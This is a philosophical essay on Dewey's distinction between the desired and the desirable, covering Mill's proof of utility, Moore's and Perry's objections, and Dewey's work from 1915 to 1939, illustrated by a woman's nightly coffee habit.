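# Dewey's distinction between the desired and the desirable

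## Liking something and judging it worth liking: Mill and Moore

The desired is what someone in fact wants, and the desirable is what is worth wanting. This distinction belongs to the theory of value, the part of philosophy that asks what is good and how anyone could know it. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) built a theory on the distinction. He treated wanting a thing as a fact about a person, and calling it worth wanting as a judgment reached by examining what the thing depends on and what it brings about. The dispute began earlier, with one paragraph by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) and an objection to it by G. E. Moore (1873–1958), who taught philosophy at Cambridge.

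A woman drinks a strong coffee at nine every evening in the café below her flat. She enjoys it and looks forward to it, but after some weeks of poor sleep she asks herself whether it is worth having. She already knows that she likes it, and she may go on liking it whatever she decides. To answer her question, she has to consider how the habit began (she used to work nights), what she really goes to the café for (it may be the company), and how she feels the next morning.

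Dewey calls her enjoyment of the coffee prizing and her inquiry into its worth appraising. The encyclopedia article *Value and Valuation* reports that he always separated these two senses of the verb "to value". To prize is to like, esteem or hold dear, which needs no reflection, while to appraise takes reflection and comparison. He used "valuation" for both and marked the difference with pairs of everyday words such as "satisfying" and "satisfactory". Ordinary speech often blurs the difference. When people speak of someone's "values", they usually mean what that person thinks good, but the word can also mean the things that really are good.

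The café owner has no access to her enjoyment or her doubts, only to receipts that show coffee on twenty-nine evenings out of thirty and tea on one. If he concludes that she ranks coffee above tea, he attributes to her an observed preference, a ranking that an onlooker infers from a person's choices, clicks, ratings or other behaviour. If she decides that the coffee is not worth the lost sleep but orders it anyway, the receipts will look the same as before.

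### Mill's argument

Mill discussed the relation between desiring something and its being desirable in order to defend utilitarianism, the doctrine that conduct should be judged by how much happiness it produces. His *Utilitarianism* appeared in a magazine in 1861 and as a book in 1863. Mill says that we ordinarily prove a thing good by showing that it leads to something else that is good, as medicine leads to health, and that nobody can prove ultimate ends good in this way. But he thinks there is a "larger meaning" of proof, in which one offers considerations that could lead a reasonable person to accept or reject a claim about ultimate ends. He offers such considerations in the fourth chapter.

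1. To ask what our ends should be is to ask what things are desirable.
2. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it.
3. In like manner, the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable is that people do actually desire it.
4. Each person desires his own happiness, so far as he believes he can attain it.
5. So happiness is a good: each person's happiness to that person, and the general happiness to all persons taken together.
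6. People desire nothing for its own sake except as a part of happiness.
7. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

People seem to desire more than happiness, and Mill knows it. They want virtue, money, power and fame, often for their own sake. He answers that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, but because it buys other things, people come by association to love it directly, and having it becomes part of what they mean by being happy. He thinks the same happens with virtue. Underlying this is a stronger thesis, that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. Mill's move to the general happiness is weak for a different reason. Sayre-McCord (2001) records in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility* that critics complain Mill slides from a good for each person to a good for everyone taken together.

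Mill's claim about evidence concerns only ends. *Mill's Utilitarianism* (Priestley, 1985; also cited as the work of D. P. Dryer), an introductory essay to his collected works, points out that on Mill's principles a thing can be desirable for its own sake and still be undesirable because of its consequences. So Mill can account for the coffee. Its pleasure is good in itself, the sleeplessness and the bad morning are bad in themselves, and if the pains outweigh the pleasure, the woman should stop drinking it. Mill held that only the fact that people want pleasure and shun pain can show that these are the right things for her to weigh, not that people should get whatever they want.

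### Moore's objection

Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means able to be seen, so the fact that people see a thing proves that it is visible. But "desirable" means what people ought to desire or what deserves desire, not what can be desired, just as "detestable" means what deserves detestation. The fact that the woman orders coffee every night proves that she can want it, but does not answer her question. Moore adds that there are bad desires as well as good ones, and that Mill himself speaks elsewhere of better and nobler objects of desire, which makes no sense if wanting a thing is enough to make it good.

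Moore's charge rests on a dilemma, which Priestley sets out. If "desirable" means "capable of being desired", the comparison with "visible" holds, but Mill has shown only that people can want happiness, not that it is good. If "desirable" means "worthy of desire", the conclusion is the one Mill needs, but the comparison no longer supports it. Mill can therefore reach his conclusion only by changing the meaning of the word partway through the argument.

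Moore also thought Mill's error came from denying that goodness is a simple property, which nobody can analyse in other terms. He called this denial the naturalistic fallacy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains. If Mill defines "good" as "desired", then "we ought to desire happiness because we do desire it" becomes "we desire happiness because we desire it", which gives no guidance about what to do. The criticism was less new than Moore's tone suggests, and reviewers at the time called his criticisms of Mill and others "not altogether original" (Hurka 2003, *Moore in the Middle*). But Moore's version was the one that lasted, and critics later used it against Dewey too.

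### The reply: desire as evidence

Part of the objection misreads Mill. He writes that people's seeing a thing proves that it is visible, and that their desiring a thing is evidence that it is desirable. He never writes that "visible" means "seen" or that "desirable" means "desired". Nor did he think that, in general, one can infer what ought to be from what is. Priestley observes that Mill devoted a whole essay, "Nature", to refuting that idea, and that he believed people should root out many of their natural propensities.

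This clears Mill of a bad definition but does not yet show that desire is evidence of anything. D. Raphael and E. W. Hall tried to help him by stressing that he disclaimed proof in the ordinary sense, but Moore had granted this and objected that the consideration Mill offers has no force at all. Priestley sides with Moore, arguing that desire could be evidence only if the mere fact that people desire a thing entailed that it is desirable. That standard is too strict, since a wet street is evidence of rain even though someone may have washed the road.

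A defender of Mill therefore needs a reason to think that desire is evidence of worth, roughly as a wet street is evidence of rain. Orsi's *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good* combines suggestions from other scholars into one argument. When a person desires something, it appears desirable to that person, a claim philosophers call the guise of the good. How things appear is normally evidence of how they are, so a desire for something is evidence that it is desirable, though further evidence can overturn it. Orsi bases the claim about appearance on Mill's own psychology, which equates finding a thing pleasant with thinking it desirable. The paper adds that "thinking it desirable" cannot mean a considered judgment here, because Mill allows that people choose a lower pleasure that attracts them more at that moment while still judging another pleasure higher. This distinction between attraction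 and judgment is close to Dewey's between prizing and appraising, which is some reason to doubt that Mill simply missed the difference.

Sayre-McCord compares desire with seeing colour. Someone who sees a tomato as red has evidence that it is red, and the evidence lies in the content of the experience (that the tomato is red), not in the fact that the experience occurred. In the same way, a person who wants happiness experiences it as good. This matters for Moore's criticism of Mill. If a desire were only an impulse towards a thing, nothing about the thing's worth could follow from it. But if a desire presents its object as good, Mill's argument starts from a claim about value and does not derive an "ought" from a plain fact. Sayre-McCord notes that the account works only if a person can want a thing without already having the concept of the good, since otherwise the concept could not come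 from desire.

This reading fits the text awkwardly, because it requires Mill to compare "desirable" with "red", and he compares it with "visible". Seeing a thing settles that it is visible, whereas seeing it as red leaves room for error. Orsi replies that to call a thing visible is to say that it is really there to be seen, so in both cases one moves from appearance to reality. This reading is possible but slightly strained. It gets some support from Mill's change of wording, from "proof" for sight and hearing to "evidence" for desire.

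Two other readings compete with the evidential one. According to the first, Mill relies on the principle that people can have a duty to desire only what they are able to desire, and their actual desires show what they are able to desire. Sayre-McCord objects that this gives no positive reason to think happiness good, since it only rules out the other candidates. Nor does it explain why Mill, at the end of the same paragraph, already counts happiness among the things that are good. The second reading is nearly the reverse of the evidential one. In *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, Millgram (2000) takes Mill to hold that reasons for wanting things come in chains, and that at the end of a chain "desirable" is simply a synonym for "desired". The conclusion then repeats the premise, as Moore said, but Mill thought every valid deduction does this, so he would not have seen it as a flaw.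 If Millgram is right, Moore described the argument correctly but was wrong to think the description damaging. It would also follow that the woman in the café can go on asking for reasons only until she reaches something she wants for no further reason.

### Testing the evidence

The argument from evidence depends on the word "normally". People know that the normal conditions for seeing colours are daylight, sound eyes and a clear view. Mill himself supplies some of the corresponding conditions for desire, and they are demanding.

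First, wanting something is evidence of its worth only if the person sees it as good. Mill, commenting on his father's psychology, describes people at the edge of a precipice who feel an impulse to throw themselves over, although they dread it. Orsi answers that such a "fixed idea" never becomes a desire. That may be right, but then we have to know a good deal about a person's state of mind before we can treat their movement towards a thing as evidence of its worth.

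Habit raises the same difficulty more often. Mill accepts that people continue from habit to do things they began for a reason, sometimes against their deliberate preference, and that they can come to desire a thing only because they are used to pursuing it. He says that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". If the nine o'clock coffee has become such a habit, then by Mill's account her ordering it is no evidence of its worth. The café owner cannot tell from his receipts whether it has become one. An observed preference is thus weaker evidence of worth than a desire in Mill's sense, because choices also come from habit and impulse.

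Experience matters too. *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good* (2025) recounts Mill's view, from an earlier chapter, that only people who have had both of two pleasures are qualified to say which is better, with the majority deciding if they disagree. The woman has slept both well and badly, so her aversion to the bad nights deserves weight. Someone who had never slept well would be a poor judge of which is better.

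Once these conditions hold, other desires and aversions can still count against a desire, as when the wish for sleep outweighs the wish for coffee. But if desire is the only evidence, as Mill says, nothing else can. Orsi sees this as a weak point and asks whether, if nobody had any aversion to destroying trees for fun, there would be no evidence at all that it was undesirable. Mill has a fair answer as far as consequences go. A botanist or a doctor can establish what an action leads to independently of what anyone wants, and desire is needed only to show whether the results are good or bad. Still, this leaves the judgment of results entirely to desire, and people can be as wrong in what they ultimately want as in how they try to get it. For example, a spiteful man may be pleased every time he takes revenge.

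Mill does correct such wants. He says that the love of money, power or fame often makes people harmful to others, and that utilitarians should approve of it only up to the point where it does more harm than good to the general happiness. But the general happiness itself counts as good because of what people want, so in effect he corrects some wants by means of others. This need not be a vicious circle, since people also correct one look at a thing by further looks. With sight, however, people also know how light and eyes work, so they can explain why a grey coat looked blue under a street lamp. Mill's account of how association turns money from a means into an end is the beginning of a similar explanation for desire, but he does not use it to ask whether the miser's love of money is a mistake, and he counts that love as part of the miser's happiness.

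If wanting a thing does not settle whether it is worth wanting, something else must. Moore thought that people recognise goodness directly, by considering a thing in isolation, and he expected this to give little practical guidance. Welchman (1997), in *Dewey and Moore on the Science of Ethics*, reports that Moore thought people knew hardly anything about the causes of good things and advised them never to break the generally accepted moral rules, even though breaking them must sometimes be right. Dewey, a founder of American pragmatism, the school that judges ideas by how they work out in practice, wanted to accept natural science in full and still keep a place for values. He thought that people could test the claim that a thing is worth wanting through experience, by acting on it and seeing what follows, because a want has conditions and consequences that they can find out.

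## Dewey separates the desired from the desirable, 1915 to 1932

To test whether a thing is worth wanting, people first have to settle what sort of claim they are testing. Dewey raised this question in 1913 in *The Problem of Values*, a list of questions for discussion. He asked whether reflection reorganises the values people already have, and whether appreciating a thing is a way of knowing its value or simply the presence of that value in experience. He gave his answers in a long essay, "The Logic of Judgments of Practice", published in a philosophical journal in 1915 and as the last chapter of a book in 1916.

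### Prizing a thing is not knowing something about it

Descartes and others after him treated enjoyment as a kind of perception, through which a person learns that a thing is good much as she learns through sight that it is red. Sayre-McCord's defence of Mill needs something similar, since it takes a desire to present its object as good. Dewey (1916), in *Essays in Experimental Logic*, rejected this view. He followed David Hume, who held that a passion represents nothing. A man's anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall. For Dewey, to find a thing good without reflection is to hold on to it, dwell on it and try to keep it there, and to find it bad is to push it away. These are ways of behaving towards the thing, so they are neither true nor false.

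He therefore called prizing and appraising "radically different" attitudes that happen to share a verb. He gives the example of a man who, out of habit, swallows whatever is in front of him. An observer may fairly say that the man acts as if he judged it to be food, but not that he made that judgment. The man judges only if he has some doubt about it, or if he reflects that it will do him good although he dislikes it. If he falls ill, a doctor may ask what he ate and decide that it was poison. No one doubts that he ate it, but whether it is food depends on what it does in the body, and knowing this requires connecting it with its effects.

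The café owner with his receipts is in the position of Dewey's onlooker. He may say that the woman acts as if she judged coffee to be better than tea, but he would be wrong to credit her with a judgment she never made. Dewey does give the owner some support, writing that a man shows his real measure of value in what he does, rather than in what he thinks or says, because the doing is the actual choice and "the completed reflection". So where a person has reflected, her action is better evidence of her judgment than her words are, but the receipts do not show whether the woman reflected.

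A person who appraises a thing stops treating it as complete in itself and considers how it bears on other things. Dewey's example is a rain shower that makes a man uncomfortable but is good for the crops. Dewey thinks the discomfort is not a judgment of value, so the man is not making two conflicting judgments. He begins to judge when he considers his wet clothes and the coming harvest as two consequences of the same shower, and favors the harvest.

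### Judging what to do

Dewey classed judgments of value as practical judgments, or judgments about what to do, such as "he had better consult a physician" or "this is a good time to build a house". The logicians he was arguing with, including Bertrand Russell, had no separate place for these. Dewey thought that describing a burning house neither helps nor hinders the fire, whereas a practical judgment concerns an unfinished situation and helps to finish it. A practical judgment also settles an end and a means together, since a sick man who decides to see a doctor judges both that he should recover his health and that his circumstances allow him to try. The judgment remains a hypothesis until someone acts on it, and Dewey says its truth or falsity lies in how the action turns out.

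Suppose a man likes lobster, knows that it gives him indigestion, and has not decided whether to eat it. Dewey holds that until he decides, the lobster has known effects but no determinate value for him. In appraising it, he decides how much tonight's pleasure and tomorrow's health should count in this choice, just as a man buying a suit decides how much cheapness should count against durability. Dewey therefore insists that value is not another name for efficiency, since the lobster is equally efficient at causing pleasure and pain whatever the man decides.

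On Dewey's account, a person who reflects on what she "really" wants is forming a new desire rather than uncovering a preference she already had. To judge value, he writes, is to "engage in instituting a determinate value where none is given". This matters for anyone who wants to learn people's values from their behaviour. The woman in the café may never have ranked company, coffee and sleep against each other before the bad nights began. If so, no analysis of her past orders could recover the ranking, because it did not yet exist.

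Dewey gives past judgments some weight, because situations resemble each other and a person who has judged one thing better than another has some reason to expect the same result next time. But he calls the force of these judgments only presumptive. It weakens when circumstances have changed, as they do quickly in modern societies, and it depends on how carefully people noted what followed when they acted on the earlier judgment. He adds that habit makes people assume a new situation is like the old one when it is not.

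### Goods that nobody compares

In *Democracy and Education* (1916), his main book on schooling, Dewey used the two senses of "to value" to decide what schools should teach. In the chapter *Educational Values* he puts prizing first and estimating second, and matches them with the common distinction between intrinsic values, which things have on their own account, and instrumental values, which they have as means to something else. He concludes that intrinsic values are not objects of judgment and that nobody can compare or rank them, which seems to put some goods beyond criticism.

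Dewey imagines a man who at various times enjoys talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating, reading a book and earning money. While the man is absorbed in one of these, he doesn't compare its worth with that of the others. The activity is "invaluable", in the literal sense that nobody is putting a value on it. When two of them compete for the same evening, he has to ask what each offers, and he can only answer by reference to something else he cares about in that situation. The goods he compares become means to it. If he is well fed and seldom gets to hear music, he will probably choose the concert, but if he is starving he will choose dinner. Dewey concludes that there is no order of value "in the abstract", apart from the needs of a situation in which someone has to choose, and that schools should therefore stop trying to rank subjects from least to most valuable.

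Dewey uses this to decide when to ask for reasons. A hungry, healthy child needs no argument for eating, but a child who is ill and refuses food, or who prefers sweets to meat and vegetables, needs to learn about consequences. A teacher need not justify Latin to pupils who are absorbed in it, though she may still ask whether something else of intrinsic worth would also be more useful to them. Dewey defends the existence of unjudged goods by a regress argument. If every good were good for something else, nobody could ever stop asking what a thing is good for, so some goods must be "just goods".

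Taken alone, the passage creates a difficulty. If every appraisal ends in something a person simply holds dear, a spiteful man could stop at his pleasure in revenge without examining it. Dewey accepts in the 1915 essay that judgment eventually "runs against the brute act of holding something dear", but he says that this liking is exempt from judgment only in the situation where it sets the limit. The man who chose the concert took his love of music for granted that evening. He can question it another day, when it interferes with something else. On this view people can examine any of their likings, though never all of them at once. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes examination depend on conflict, and a spiteful man whose revenge never interferes with anything else he cares about may never examine his pleasure in it.

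### Perry's objection

The main rival theory came from Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher and one of the American "new realists", who held that the things people know exist independently of being known. *The Definition of Value* (1914) uses "interest" for any liking or disliking, and defines value as the fulfilment of interest. Against the view that liking is a way of perceiving value, Perry argued that interest either makes things valuable or detects a value they already have. If it detects value, then value is a quality like yellow, as Moore supposed, but Perry could find no such quality. He concluded that liking an object creates its value, and that knowing its value means knowing that someone likes it.

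Dewey agreed with Perry that liking is not knowing, but they disagreed about what role that leaves for judgment. Perry held that a judgment of value is a judgment about interests and otherwise "like any other judgment". His example, which Welchman (2002) quotes at length in *Logic and Judgments of Practice*, is a visitor to the Louvre who likes the *Mona Lisa* on the supposition that Leonardo painted it. The visitor judges that he likes the picture, which is an ordinary report about himself, and that Leonardo painted it, which is an ordinary claim about history. His liking is no more a judgment than his walking into the building. Perry thought that philosophers had mixed the two judgments and the liking together and called the mixture a special "judgment of value".

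In the chapter *The Object of Interest* of a later book, *Realms of Value*, Perry called the supporting beliefs "mediating judgments", because they give an interest its object without being about value. For example, a man wants a drug because he believes that it cures insomnia. If he loses this belief he will stop wanting the drug, but the belief is about cause and effect and does not ascribe value to anything. Likewise, people who rejoiced at the Allied victory in 1945 had to believe that the Allies had won, which is not a belief about value either.

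The objection challenges the core of Dewey's theory. When the woman in the café finds out that coffee keeps her awake, she wants it less. Perry can fully describe this as her acquiring a causal belief that changed her interest. On his account, she did not discover that the coffee had been less valuable than she thought, because its value was her wanting it. Dewey says that we judge worth by examining conditions and consequences, but Perry can reply that this examination tells us only about conditions and consequences.

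Perry also does not have to accept every impulse. He holds that an organised life is better than one of disorderly indulgence, because a person who organises her interests fulfils more of them. The interest of a community can outweigh a private one for the same reason. "The more the better" is the only principle he needs. He can say that the woman should give up the coffee if sleep and good mornings fulfil more of her interests, without a separate realm of the desirable.

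Welchman notes that Perry published a direct reply to Dewey in 1917. Dewey's 1915 essay already contains the materials for an answer. Dewey agrees that facts about causes are not appraisals, and calls them "data for" an appraisal. The man with the lobster has all the mediating judgments he could want and still has something to decide. Perry's list of the visitor's beliefs and likings leaves out this further step of deciding how much the facts should count in a particular choice. Welchman applies the point to the *Mona Lisa*. A woman who calls the picture especially valuable because Leonardo painted it is comparing things she might do, perhaps seeing it instead of other paintings when she cannot see them all in one visit. To check her claim, someone would have to know what else she could have done and what followed from her choice. Measuring her reaction to the picture would not test it.

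Perry could answer that this further step is one more interest. If the man finally prefers his health to the lobster, then he has a stronger liking for health, and Dewey has described a preference and called it a judgment. This reply has some force, since Dewey himself says that reflection ends in a new desire. But Perry then has to use his principle of quantity to explain why one outcome is better than another, and Dewey's argument against hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only good, also applies to quantity of interest. If the best act is the one that yields the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, a man whose conduct gives him pangs of sympathy can improve the balance by persisting until he no longer feels them. The total depends on his character, which his choices help to shape. If fulfilled interests are counted instead of pleasures, he can raise the total by losing the interests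 that are hard to fulfil. Perry can answer the case of the callous man by counting the interests of the people he hurts, but it is less clear what Perry can say about an interest that everybody could be trained out of.

### Enjoyment passes into appraisal

In the 1915 essay, a person enjoys things without judging them until some conflict makes her stop and think. In *Experience and Nature* (1925), Dewey separated enjoying from judging much less sharply. He writes, in passages collected in Eames's *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* (1961), that the enjoyment of goods "passes insensibly and inevitably into appraisal". The first experience of a thing as good may be "dumb" and "formless", but when the person meets the thing again, her perception contains at least the beginnings of criticism. As soon as people talk about what they value, or sort it into kinds,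 they have started to ask where it comes from and what it leads to, and so to consider its eventual as well as its apparent goodness.

Dewey's reason is that immediate goods do not last. The senses tire and circumstances change, so goods are as "unstable as the forms of clouds". Nobody can enjoy things for long without noticing what helps the enjoyment and what spoils it. This explains how the woman knows by the twentieth evening that the coffee is better when her friend is there and worse when she has an early start, although she has never sat down to appraise anything. If Dewey is right, the onlooker's problem also changes. An adult's choices are seldom pure habit or pure judgment. They usually involve some appraisal, but nobody can tell from the choices alone how much or how good it was.

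Eames doubts that this account of how prizing becomes appraising fits Dewey's general theory of inquiry. In that theory, thinking begins with a problematic situation, where habit or impulse is blocked and a person has to inquire before she can go on. She feels the disturbance as a shock, and Eames finds it hard to see how one can pass "insensibly" into a state that begins that way. Eames also argues that Dewey has a problem whether prizing and appraising differ in kind or only in degree. If they differ in kind, he has to explain how a person's later ideas about value can agree with her earlier enjoyment. If they differ only in degree, then either all appraisal is reduced to feeling or everything turns out to be thought.

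The second half of this argument is weaker. Day passes into night by degrees, but the two are still different. Dewey later held that the difference is one of emphasis, and admitted in 1949 that some of his earlier writings had separated the two too far. Eames's question about the shock is harder to dismiss. The best defense of Dewey is that small adjustments go on all the time, and that deliberate inquiry starts when they fail.

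### The paired words of 1929

Dewey gave the distinction its best-known form in *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929). He argues there against two views. The first holds that standards of value are eternal, lie beyond experience, and are known through reason or revelation. The second, which he calls the empirical theory, holds that being enjoyed and being a value are the same thing. At one point he describes it as identifying values with the objects of "any interest as such", which is Perry's position almost word for word. Dewey agrees that values are tied to liking and enjoyment, but he objects that the theory accepts enjoyments without asking how they arose.

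Dewey begins from ordinary language. Someone who says that a thing is enjoyed reports a fact, just as if they had said it was sweet or red, and the report is either correct or incorrect. Someone who calls the thing enjoyable claims that it meets certain conditions, and that claim needs different support. The same holds for "desired" and "desirable". The fact that people desire something "only raises the question" of its desirability, and Dewey remarks that only an immature child tries to settle the question by repeating "I want it". He lists many similar pairs, among them "admired" and "admirable", and "blamed" and "blameworthy". He says that the number of examples doesn't strengthen the argument but does convey how deep the distinction goes.

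Dewey therefore agrees with Moore, against the simplest reading of Mill, about what "desirable" means. But Moore relied on recognizing goodness directly, while Dewey thought that people could find out whether a thing meets the conditions for being desirable. Welchman suggests that the distinction also explains one of Moore's puzzles. If someone says that pleasure is good, it still makes sense to ask whether pleasure is good. Moore inferred that "good" cannot mean "pleasant". Dewey can say that the speaker first reported that she likes pleasure, and then asked how it ranks against the other things open to her.

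Dewey's contrast between "satisfying" and "satisfactory" adds a reference to time. A satisfying thing pleases someone now. To call it satisfactory is to say that it "will do", by which Dewey means both that it will go on serving and that it will bring about certain results. This is a prediction, and it can be wrong. The speaker also adopts an attitude of trying to keep the thing going or make it secure. Dewey says that finding a thing satisfying may even be a warning, since people learn from experience to be wary of some of their strongest satisfactions.

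For Dewey, a report that someone liked something makes no claim on what she does next, but a judgment that it is worth liking does. He says that such a judgment holds *de jure* (by right) and not only *de facto* (in fact). People often pass from the report to the judgment without noticing. They enjoy a thing and then, to justify themselves, assert that it is a value, treating the bare fact of enjoyment as if it had authority.

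Dewey says that even those who equate value with enjoyment do not hold that we should go on liking a thing because we once liked it. They agree that people should cultivate some tastes rather than others. Yet if every enjoyment is a value simply because someone enjoys it, one liking is as good as another and there is no ground for cultivating any. We could then use judgment to report likings but not to guide how people form them. Perry can reply with his principle of quantity, which lets him recommend the tastes that allow more fulfilment overall. But to apply it he must ask what a taste leads to, and Dewey says this inquiry is what turns a liking into a value.

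The contrast between "That thing has been eaten" and "That thing is edible" comes closest to showing what such an inquiry finds. Anyone who saw the meal can confirm that the thing was eaten. To know that it is edible, one has to understand how it interacts with the body well enough to predict its effects on whoever eats it. A mushroom that someone has eaten may turn out the next day to be inedible. This comparison is better than Mill's comparison with "visible", because people can eat a thing that isn't edible but can't see a thing that isn't visible.

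The comparison between the desirable and the edible has a weakness. A lobster is edible, but a man with a weak stomach still has to decide whether to eat it. Whether something is edible depends on its effects, and in 1915 Dewey had held that knowing the effects leaves the choice open. In 1929 he writes that judgments about values "are" judgments about the conditions and results of experienced objects, and then adds that they concern what "should" regulate our desires. Most of the later controversy was about whether judgments about conditions and results can establish what should regulate our desires, which the American philosopher Morton White denied.

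Dewey gave a social reason for distinguishing the desired from the desirable. He thought most people spend their energy on whatever enjoyments their circumstances allow, and that external conditions, rather than their own judgment, control what they enjoy. Calling every such enjoyment a value endorses those conditions. In the café example, the receipts reflect the woman's liking for coffee, but also the fact that the café is the only warm room open on her street at nine.

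### Enjoyment as raw material

Dewey's remedy was to treat enjoyments as science treats perceptions. Before the experimental method, he says, people took what they directly perceived as knowledge or appealed to principles of pure reason to correct it. Modern science began when investigators treated direct experience as a problem and as material to transform. They varied conditions, observed which changes occurred together, and so came to know objects through the connections on which they depend. Merely feeling heat does not tell a person what it is, but producing it under conditions he controls teaches him much more about it and changes what it means to him when he feels it again.

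Dewey applies this to value in stages. A person first enjoys something, and the enjoyment is only a "problematic good", a possible value. She then finds out what the enjoyment depends on and what it leads to. This gives her an idea of a value, which Dewey distinguishes from a value itself. Finally she acts on the idea, and if she is right, she gets a more secure enjoyment that she understands. The woman in the café might suspect that she comes for the company and that the caffeine ruins her sleep. For a fortnight she goes at five in the afternoon instead, when her friend is also free. If she enjoys the hour as much and sleeps well, the test has confirmed her judgment. If she misses the late evening, she has learned that she was wrong about what she liked.

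By this analogy, Dewey would treat moral rules as hypotheses, which people should test by acting on them and change when the results are bad. He saw a moral law, like a law in physics, as a formula for how to respond when certain conditions occur. He hoped that people would one day be as ashamed of holding a principle out of loyalty as they would be of accepting a scientific theory out of reverence for Newton. He also argued that scientists continually make value judgments, such as judging that certain facts are worth treating as evidence or that a particular experiment is advisable.

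Several passages in the chapter limit this claim, which critics often read as a promise that science will tell people what to want. In one, Dewey writes that there is "no value except where there is satisfaction". Judging a thing enjoyable adds something to enjoying it but does not replace it, just as a physicist's account of heat does not replace warmth. So an expert who has worked out what would be good for the woman has at most a well-supported idea, and there is no value in the case until she, or somebody, finds the result satisfying.

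Dewey also limits what anyone may infer from past likings. They are indispensable, since without them nobody could form any idea of what enjoyments depend on, but he calls them tools and denies that they are "the arbiters of things to be further enjoyed". Remembering that one liked something shows nothing about its value until one has judged, as well as possible, what led to the liking and what came of it. A complete record of the woman's orders for ten years would be useful evidence for that judgment, but would not by itself show the value of what she ordered.

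Dewey remarks in passing that a person undoubtedly likes what she likes, but that it is "not so easy to state just what is liked" as people assume. Investigators in physics can usually agree on the reading from which they start, but with liking even the starting point is in doubt. A person's receipts may show that she bought coffee, but she may have liked the conversation, or half an hour away from the flat. Someone who begins from the wrong description will look for the conditions of the wrong thing, however careful the rest of his inquiry is.

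Dewey held that human enjoyments depend on far more factors than physical events do, especially when social relations are involved, and he thought it would be "too optimistic" to say that there was yet enough scientific knowledge to regulate value judgments very extensively. He used technology to show both what the method can do and its limits. People obtained light, heat and fast travel by studying how to produce them, but their enjoyment of these things does not guarantee that only good will follow. He recalls Plato's point that a doctor may know how to heal a man without knowing whether it is better for the man to be healed.

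That example shows the most serious difference between the two cases. In an experiment on heat, the final thermometer reading does not depend on what the experimenter cares about. An experiment on value ends in another satisfaction, and one can ask whether it is worth having, as one could ask of the first. Dewey replies that enjoyments which result from insight into their connections are better founded. They are "not repented of" and leave no bitter after-taste. This can be tested, since the woman will know within weeks whether she regrets the change. The test helps less with a man who understands exactly what his revenge does to its victim and never regrets it. Dewey can say that such a man should look further, to how revenge changes him and the people he lives among, but the comparison with physics does not show whether those results ought to matter to him.

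### The apparent and the real good in 1932

In 1932 Dewey and James Hayden Tufts published a thoroughly revised edition of *Ethics*, their 1908 textbook. In it Dewey described the distinction in older terms, as one between apparent and real goods. A strong desire makes many things look good that look bad when we are calmer. The Greeks emphasized this, and some of their successors concluded that reason should overrule desire. Dewey held instead that a real good must both satisfy desire and stand up to impartial, far-sighted reflection.

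Dewey emphasizes the person more here than he did in 1929, when he said that value belongs only to those likings "that judgment has approved". To approve a liking, one must judge one's own wants as well as their objects, and ask which wants one is willing to have and to strengthen. The woman who has moved her visits to the afternoon may still want to go to the café at nine, but she no longer approves of that want and would be glad to lose it.

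## How appraisal changes a desire: Theory of Valuation and its correction, 1939 to 1949

The woman who has moved her café visits to the afternoon may still want to go at nine. Disapproving of a want does not remove it, so Dewey needed to explain how judging a want can change it. His fullest explanation is in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), a 67-page book he wrote for the International Encyclopedia of Unified Science. The series editors wanted to show that all the sciences could share one language. Many of their allies were logical empiricists, who held that a statement about the world has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it, and some of them thought that value statements fail this test. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer had argued in 1936 that a person who calls an act wrong expresses a feeling about it and states nothing true or false.

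Dewey wanted to show that people can test claims about value, so he needed to start from something observable. One may fear that a theory of value that begins with what people observably do will end by endorsing it. The German philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed the book, recalled that ideas such as natural law and the rights of man had first gained force among earlier positivists. Nobody could verify those ideas by observation, and nobody was meant to, because they did not describe the existing state of things. But Dewey did not mean to stop at observation. As Eames notes, he thought a list of everything people have liked or prized would be only a sociological report.

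### Prizing that an onlooker can observe

In 1915 Dewey described liking as a way of behaving towards a thing, though he let psychologists count emotions as part of the behaviour. According to Elizabeth Anderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he was stricter in 1939, when he questioned whether inner feelings belong in a description of prizing at all. McDonald explains in *Dewey’s Theory of Values* that Dewey rejected any "private, introspective view of the field of values" because nobody can observe a private state, and so nobody can investigate it scientifically. But a person who cherishes a thing looks after it, and other people can see whether she does.

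Dewey therefore proposed to measure how much a person values an end by "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means" to it, whatever he says about how precious it is. Suppose the woman puts money aside each week for her evenings in the café and has turned down better-paid late shifts to keep them. A neighbour calls the café the heart of the street but goes in only when it rains. By Dewey's measure, she prizes the café more than the neighbour does.

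This measure covers much more than the owner's receipts. A receipt records that she ordered coffee rather than tea, a choice that took no effort either way. Her care for the evenings includes everything she does over weeks to bring them about and protect them, so we learn more about what she prizes from how she arranges her week than from what she orders.

The measure shows how much a person prizes something, not whether it deserves that care. A gambler who sells his furniture to go on playing works hard to secure the means, and Dewey can grant that he prizes gambling. The measure is harder to apply to people who want something but do nothing about it.

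Dewey distinguished a desire from a wish. Desire, he held, arises "when it is necessary to bring something into existence which is lacking", or to protect something under threat, and both take effort, while a wish takes none. A man may think how pleasant life would be if things were different and leave it at that, or he may long for something that no effort could bring, like the baby who cries for the moon. A woman who complains about her nights and orders another coffee only wishes for sleep, but she desires it when she asks her friend to meet her at five.

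The distinction works well for people who could act but do not, and less well for people who cannot act. A prisoner who longs for his family but can neither visit nor write makes no effort to reach them, because he has no means of doing so. An observer who judged by effort would class his longing as a daydream. Dewey can answer that the prisoner would act as soon as he could. But then the observer has to judge what the prisoner would do in other circumstances, and conduct alone is no longer enough to show what he prizes.

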